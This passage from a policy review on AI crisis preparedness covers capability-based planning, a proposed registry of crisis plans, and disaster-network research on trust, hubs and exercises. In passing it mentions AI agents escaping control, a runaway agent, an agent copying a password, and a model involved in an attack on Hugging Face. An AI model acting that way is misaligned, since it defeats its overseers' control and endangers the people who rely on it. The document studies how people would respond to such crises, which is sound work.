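They then rated its effectiveness, *E*, and its harmful side effects, *X*, from 1 to 3. Governments can apply different rules to the same ratings. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability scores a point for each scenario in which it meets a need, *E* is at least 2 and *X* is at most 2. A stricter rule counts only scenarios in which *E* is 3, meaning the capability would change the course of the crisis.

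The two leading capabilities under nearly every rule were forms of coordination: mobilising institutions and joint international action. But under the strict rule, mobilising institutions met the test in only 4 per cent of scenarios, which would be one of the 28, while containing deployed models met it in 32 per cent, which would be nine. So coordination helped a little almost everywhere but was rarely enough to stop a crisis. The no-regret rule also favours coordination, because a meeting seldom harms anyone, whereas shutting down a model that hospitals use might.

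The researchers thought a government could improvise only one of the capabilities they rated. Some loss-of-control scenarios required up to twelve of them at once, so a single gap could make the response fail. As cheap first steps, the researchers recommended that governments name a lead institution for each class of crisis and check which trusted contacts they already have with developers, suppliers and allied regulators.

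The evidence for this ranking is thin, as the researchers stress. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. A complete set of ratings would take 65 × 28 = 1,820 assessments. Different scenarios could change the order. The method also measures what governments would need, not what they have, and does not specify when they should act. The recommendation to name a lead institution is still sensible, but WannaCry supports it better than the pilot does, because British health bodies took hours to settle who was in charge.

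### Exchanging "if this, then that" plans

Many frontier developers already publish commitments to apply specific safeguards if a model reaches a given capability. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, published in March 2026 by one of the researchers behind the pilot, argues that these plans cover only what a company will do about its own models. Hospitals, cloud providers and governments have to guess how the company will behave in a crisis, and vice versa.

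Two organizations' crisis plans can each be reasonable but fail when carried out together. A developer might expect the cloud provider to cut off a runaway agent, while the provider waits for the developer to ask. Something similar happened after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI encrypted the model responsible to contain it, which prevented outside investigators from questioning it. If OpenAI and the investigators had known each other's plans, they could have agreed beforehand on a safe way to keep the model available for study.

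The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent technical panel with rotating members would write crisis scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and overlaps, and suggest changes. Many people could see the scenarios, but only the authority and the organisations concerned would see the plans.

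The authority could discourage empty promises by rewarding good plans with access to public computing resources or government contracts. It could also require a company to post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

The argument for the registry draws on experiments about climate change in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a disaster. When they did not know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the danger and would all have preferred to avoid it. The paper argues from this that AI companies will also hold back if they do not know what others will do. That is plausible, but the players' uncertainty was about how much money they needed, whereas a registry would mainly reveal how other organisations intend to respond to a danger.

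Companies have good reasons to resist. A published trigger limits their freedom to negotiate with regulators, and a detailed plan could show competitors what a model can do or show attackers where the defences are weak. Governments that distrust each other would share even less. The paper concedes that a worldwide registry is unrealistic for now and suggests starting within one country, or between close allies such as the United States and Britain. The participants would not need identical rules if their procedures were compatible.

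A registry could also do harm if people mistook a filed plan for the ability to carry it out. Britain's health department had a plan for cyber attacks before WannaCry but had never tested it locally. The paper therefore lists regular exercises among the minimum requirements, along with a set of scenarios, a few willing participants and someone to review the plans they file. An unannounced exercise, on a Saturday night for example, would quickly show which participants could carry out their plans.

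## Research on what makes crisis networks effective

Most arguments for building AI expert networks rely on individual cases, in which general lessons are hard to separate from local circumstances. Disaster researchers have tried to avoid this problem by comparing networks. They usually ask responders whom they contacted during an emergency, then look for patterns associated with good or bad outcomes. Most of this research deals with wildfires, storms and epidemics, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

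### Three emergencies that crossed borders

In *Crisis management from a relational perspective*, Bravo-Laguna (2024) compared the organisations that responded to three emergencies: the Icelandic volcanic ash cloud that grounded flights across Europe in 2010, the Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, and Cyclones Idai and Kenneth, which struck Mozambique in 2019. He gave senior officials a list of organisations and asked which of them their own organisation had exchanged information with. This method picks up phone calls and conversations that don't appear in official documents. Every organisation surveyed about the ash cloud and the cyclones replied, as did 42 of the 48 surveyed about Ebola.

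He judged success by how quickly a response ended the threat and how well it limited loss of life and money, compared with similar crises. By this standard, the ash cloud and cyclone responses succeeded. He counted the Ebola response as a failure because the outbreak lasted longer than any before it, whereas governments had stopped SARS within months. The comparison with SARS is harsh because Liberia, Guinea and Sierra Leone had far fewer doctors and laboratories than Hong Kong or Singapore.

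| | Ash cloud | Ebola | Cyclones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged | Success | Failure | Success |
| Organisations | 24 | 42 | 23 |
| Links reported | 211 | 720 | 255 |
| Share of all possible links | 38% | 42% | 50% |
| Average steps between two organisations | 1.66 | 1.61 | 1.54 |
| Centralisation, from 0 to 1 | 0.418 | 0.421 | 0.424 |

Centralisation measures how far contacts concentrate on a few organisations. It was almost identical in all three networks, so it cannot explain why the Ebola network failed. The number of links cannot explain the failure either, because the Ebola network was denser than one successful network and sparser than the other.

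Bravo-Laguna then used an exponential random graph model, which tests whether a pattern of links occurs more often than expected by chance, given the other patterns in the model. Ordinary regression would be misleading because one link can affect whether another forms. In the ash cloud network, an organisation's odds of reporting a link to another were about 4.4 times as high if the other had reported a link to it. Links tended to be reciprocal in all three networks, including the one that failed, so reciprocity is evidently not enough for success.

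The clearest difference was in how likely non-governmental organisations (NGOs), such as medical charities, were to report contact with international organisations, such as UN agencies. The model's baseline was the odds of an international organisation reporting contact with a government. The odds of an NGO reporting contact with an international organisation were about half that baseline in the Ebola network and 2.6 times the baseline in the cyclone network. The ash cloud network included no NGOs, so this finding comes from one success and one failure. International organisations' reports of contact with NGOs showed no clear pattern.

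Bravo-Laguna suggests that the isolation of NGOs might explain the poor response to Ebola, because groups such as Doctors Without Borders did much of the early work. But his own figures show that Doctors Without Borders, the most important of these NGOs, was well known, though others may have been isolated. Of the other 41 organisations, 31 named it as a contact, more than named any other body except WHO.

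Three networks can suggest a hypothesis but not establish it. Only one response failed, so anything peculiar to the Ebola outbreak could explain the result, including its length, the disease itself or the size of the network. A long and failing response might also have worn down relations between organisations, rather than poor relations causing the failure. Officials' memories are another weakness, because both organisations remembered the contact in 80 per cent of the links that documents confirmed for the ash cloud, but only 41 per cent for Ebola. Bravo-Laguna warns against generalising and notes that none of the three crises was man-made.

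He also asked only whether organisations communicated, not what they did together. *Multiplexity in Conceptualizing Network Effectiveness in Emergency Management* (Hu, Sadiq and Kapucu, 2022) argues that researchers should distinguish between kinds of relationship when they judge a network. For instance, two agencies might exchange daily reports but never lend each other staff.

### Hubs and direct links

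If each of *n* organisations has a direct link to every other, the network needs

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

links. Twelve organisations would need 66. If they all communicate through one of their number, they need only 11, which are much easier to keep up to date.

A hub also carries messages quickly for the number of links it uses. When one of twelve organisations acts as the hub, a message between any two of them takes at most two steps, whereas a chain with the same 11 links needs 11 steps to carry a message from end to end. The hub can also compare everyone's reports, so it may notice that three companies have described the same fault.

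But the hub can become a bottleneck. If it rings the other eleven members one at a time and each call takes ten minutes, informing everyone takes 110 minutes. If all twelve had each other's phone numbers and passed the warning on at once, the number of members informed could double every ten minutes, and everyone would know within 40. If everybody answers, a conference call would solve this problem, as it did for the SARS laboratories.

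The greater danger is losing the hub altogether. If an attack cuts off the hub's communications, none of the other eleven organisations can reach one another through the network. In the fully linked network, they would still have 55 direct links with one another.

A compromise is to link two hubs to each other and to all ten other members. This takes 21 links, and the network stays connected if either hub is lost. Bravo-Laguna's three networks had a broadly similar shape, with a well-connected core and a looser periphery.

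A network's core also needs people who can share its work. CNA (2016), an American research organisation, found that facilitators in disaster networks bridged gaps between members and kept hubs from being overloaded. *The Structure of Effective Governance of Disaster Response Networks* (Nowell, Steelman and colleagues, 2018) describes the underlying difficulty as combining central coordination with the freedom to adjust quickly when conditions change. Without a centre, members may spend too long negotiating over who should lead.

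### Trust formed before the emergency

Nowell and Steelman (2015), in *Communication under Fire*, studied communication between agencies at three major wildfires near populated areas. They distinguished between responders who knew each other personally and those who only had similar institutional backgrounds. Personal acquaintance seemed to matter more. The worst communication occurred between people who had similar backgrounds but had never met.

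A research brief by the Northwest Fire Science Consortium explains that people who know each other and do similar work make assumptions about how the other understands the situation. Strangers with different jobs may be more careful to explain themselves. AI evaluators could easily make the same mistake. Two of them might agree that an agent had "escaped" when one means that it reached the internet and the other means that it took control of the computer it was running on.

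*Choose your collaborators wisely* (2022), a study of wildfire responders in Canada and Sweden, found that having more contacts did not make responders more effective. They did better when those working on the same task collaborated, or when one of them handled two tasks that depended on each other. If responders had no earlier relationships, lacked recent experience or faced an unclear chain of command, collaboration helped only when several of them worked together across several connected tasks.

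For an AI emergency, this suggests bringing together the people who would share a task, such as a developer's engineers and the hospital technicians who would have to disconnect its model. A large conference might produce many contacts, but few between people who would share a task.

An emergency manager in Alberta told Canadian and Swedish researchers that response happens at the "speed of trust", with no time for second-guessing decisions, according to The Conversation's *Joining forces*. Such trust may suit a fire crew, but an official dealing with an AI company needs a narrower kind. The official should be able to rely on engineers to say honestly what they know, and still have someone else check their findings.

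The studies on trust share a weakness. People who know many colleagues may also be more experienced, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. Measuring relationships before a disaster could partly deal with this, but Faas, Velez and colleagues (2019) point out that researchers rarely know where one will happen. Researchers therefore have to survey many possible responders or predict the next emergency. If they wait until afterwards, people whose work went well may remember their relationships as better than they were.

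### Go-betweens and joint exercises

Networks also depend on people who connect groups that would otherwise have no contact. Faas et al. (2017) compared the people responders expected to rely on as go-betweens in 21 large wildfires with those who actually filled the role. They noted that little research had tested how effective such people are. A go-between in these networks might link two fire crews, so the research provides little evidence about people who can translate between scientists and ministers.

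The ash cloud is a closer parallel. Aircraft engine makers such as General Electric and Pratt & Whitney did not normally take part in airspace decisions, but regulators needed their help to determine how much ash an engine could safely tolerate. Those discussions led to a higher limit, which allowed more flights. Two public bodies, the European Aviation Safety Agency and the European Commission, were by far the most frequent intermediaries between other organisations in the network. An AI security institute could be a similar intermediary between developers and ministers, although Bravo-Laguna's figures don't show what information passed through the two European bodies.

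Exercises are meant to build this familiarity in advance. CNA found that training together can increase trust, and that a lack of trust had delayed or halted responses. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend scenario exercises, citing their interviews and earlier literature. But greater trust does not guarantee better decisions, and numerical evidence is scarce. Simon's earthquake simulation, for example, did not compare trained and untrained groups.

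A better test would compare how quickly organisations that had drilled together and similar ones that had not made decisions in later emergencies. Until someone does this, the best reason to hold exercises is that they expose faults, as the seismologists' trial data exchanges did.

### Networks built before or during a crisis

Two papers on AI emergencies seem to disagree about when crisis networks form. Wilkinson and colleagues write that crises accelerate existing mechanisms but "rarely create them from scratch". *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* cites the same Chatham House paper as evidence that networks in the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19 were "built during crises rather than before them".

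The citation for the financial crisis is wrong. Chatham House says the crisis mainly empowered existing institutions. Even the Financial Stability Board, which governments created in response, succeeded an earlier forum.

The WannaCry case is less clear. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new but already in place, and Chatham House does not say how old the informal connections around it were.

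The best evidence for the planning paper comes from COVID-19. Chatham House describes the global response as improvised and says that many governments centralised communication between scientists and decision-makers during the pandemic. However, it presents that improvisation as a failure that should be avoided. Britain's SAGE was also already more than ten years old by the time of the pandemic.

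The two views are easier to reconcile if a network's formal structure can be new while the personal relationships behind it are older. The Conficker Working Group and the SARS laboratory network were both new structures built largely on existing relationships. Bravo-Laguna likewise found that crisis networks combine organisations that regularly work together with others that join for the emergency.

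This explanation does not cover every case, because a new body can also become central. During the Ebola outbreak, the United Nations created a new mission, and 29 of the other 41 organisations named it as a contact. However, Bravo-Laguna regards the need to create it as evidence that the initial response had failed.

Relying on old friendships can also leave useful people out, as it did with Conficker. If an engineer changes jobs, her contacts may go with her. AI networks therefore need permanent duty desks in addition to personal contacts, and a quick way to admit useful people their members don't know.

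### Objections to expert networks

Some critics think close-knit experts will reinforce each other's mistakes, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry also raised concerns about groupthink. Bravo-Laguna notes that organisations which deal mainly with others like themselves may rely too much on familiar solutions. But the successful cyclone network had many links between similar organisations, so such links are not harmful in themselves. A network can reduce the risk by asking a second group to reproduce important findings before seeing the first group's explanation.

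Capture by developers is harder to prevent because officials need information from the companies they oversee. The industry also has money to lobby. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a report that digital companies' spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025.

In the ash cloud crisis, airlines, which had an obvious financial interest, argued that resuming flights quickly would be safe. Engine makers had an interest too, but they also had knowledge that regulators lacked, so excluding them would probably have led to a worse decision. A reasonable rule is to let companies supply evidence, require them to declare their interests, and give the decision to someone who does not work for them. This works only if the government has staff who can check the evidence.

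Poorer countries may be left out because they have few AI specialists and no large developers. Chatham House proposes regional crisis hubs, and shared laboratories and monitoring centres that these countries could use. The disaster cases show that rich countries do not have to dominate a response. In the cyclone network, 20 of the other 22 organisations named Mozambique's government as a contact, the most for any organisation. But Mozambique had authority over the territory where the harm occurred, so others had to work with it. A country that only uses a foreign AI model has less leverage, so it would need a guaranteed place in the network before an emergency.

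Companies may also object that sharing information would help competitors. Chatham House suggests anonymous or combined reports as a temporary substitute where rivalry prevents full disclosure. These could show that several developers have seen the same fault, but would be of little use to a hospital that needs to know which server to block.

Competition law is a related worry because it generally restricts agreements between rivals on matters such as prices and output. Sharing the technical signs of an attack is unlikely to resemble a cartel, but an agreement between companies to delay a product could raise more serious questions. Competition authorities could state in advance what they will allow, and a government could order a restriction itself so that companies do not have to agree on one.

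Finally, nobody elects these experts. Critics of the response to the 2008 financial crisis complained that it entrenched the power of technocrats. Experts who only advise can answer that ministers remain responsible, but the Conficker volunteers blocked web addresses on their own authority, so they could not give that answer. For emergency powers over AI systems, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend public scrutiny and limits set by the courts. An expiry date would also help, because the Conficker blocking lasted much longer than its organisers expected.

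### Disagreement among AI experts

AI experts as a whole do not form an epistemic community in Haas's sense, partly because they lack a common policy aim. Chatham House finds that some advocates of AI governance want to prevent human extinction, some want to protect national industries, and some want rules that would speed up AI development.

They also disagree about what is likely to happen. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* cites a 2024 survey of thousands of AI researchers as evidence that their predictions of when AI will reach advanced capabilities differ by orders of magnitude. Some could be preparing for a danger they expect within a few years, while others think it is many decades away.

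Smaller groups come closer to Haas's definition. The scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety have agreed on several red lines, and the AI security institutes are developing common standards of evidence through joint testing. Nuclear arms control experts were also divided into factions, according to Adler, but still influenced policy.

Disagreements about the long-term danger of AI affect experts' advice more than their diagnosis. Two engineers who disagree completely about that danger can read the same log and agree that an agent copied a password, but they may then recommend opposite responses. One who fears that this is the first sign of a wider loss of control might want to shut down every copy of the model, while the other might replace the password and leave the service running. An official who receives only their recommendations could conclude that they disagree about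 the facts, so she should ask for the diagnosis separately.
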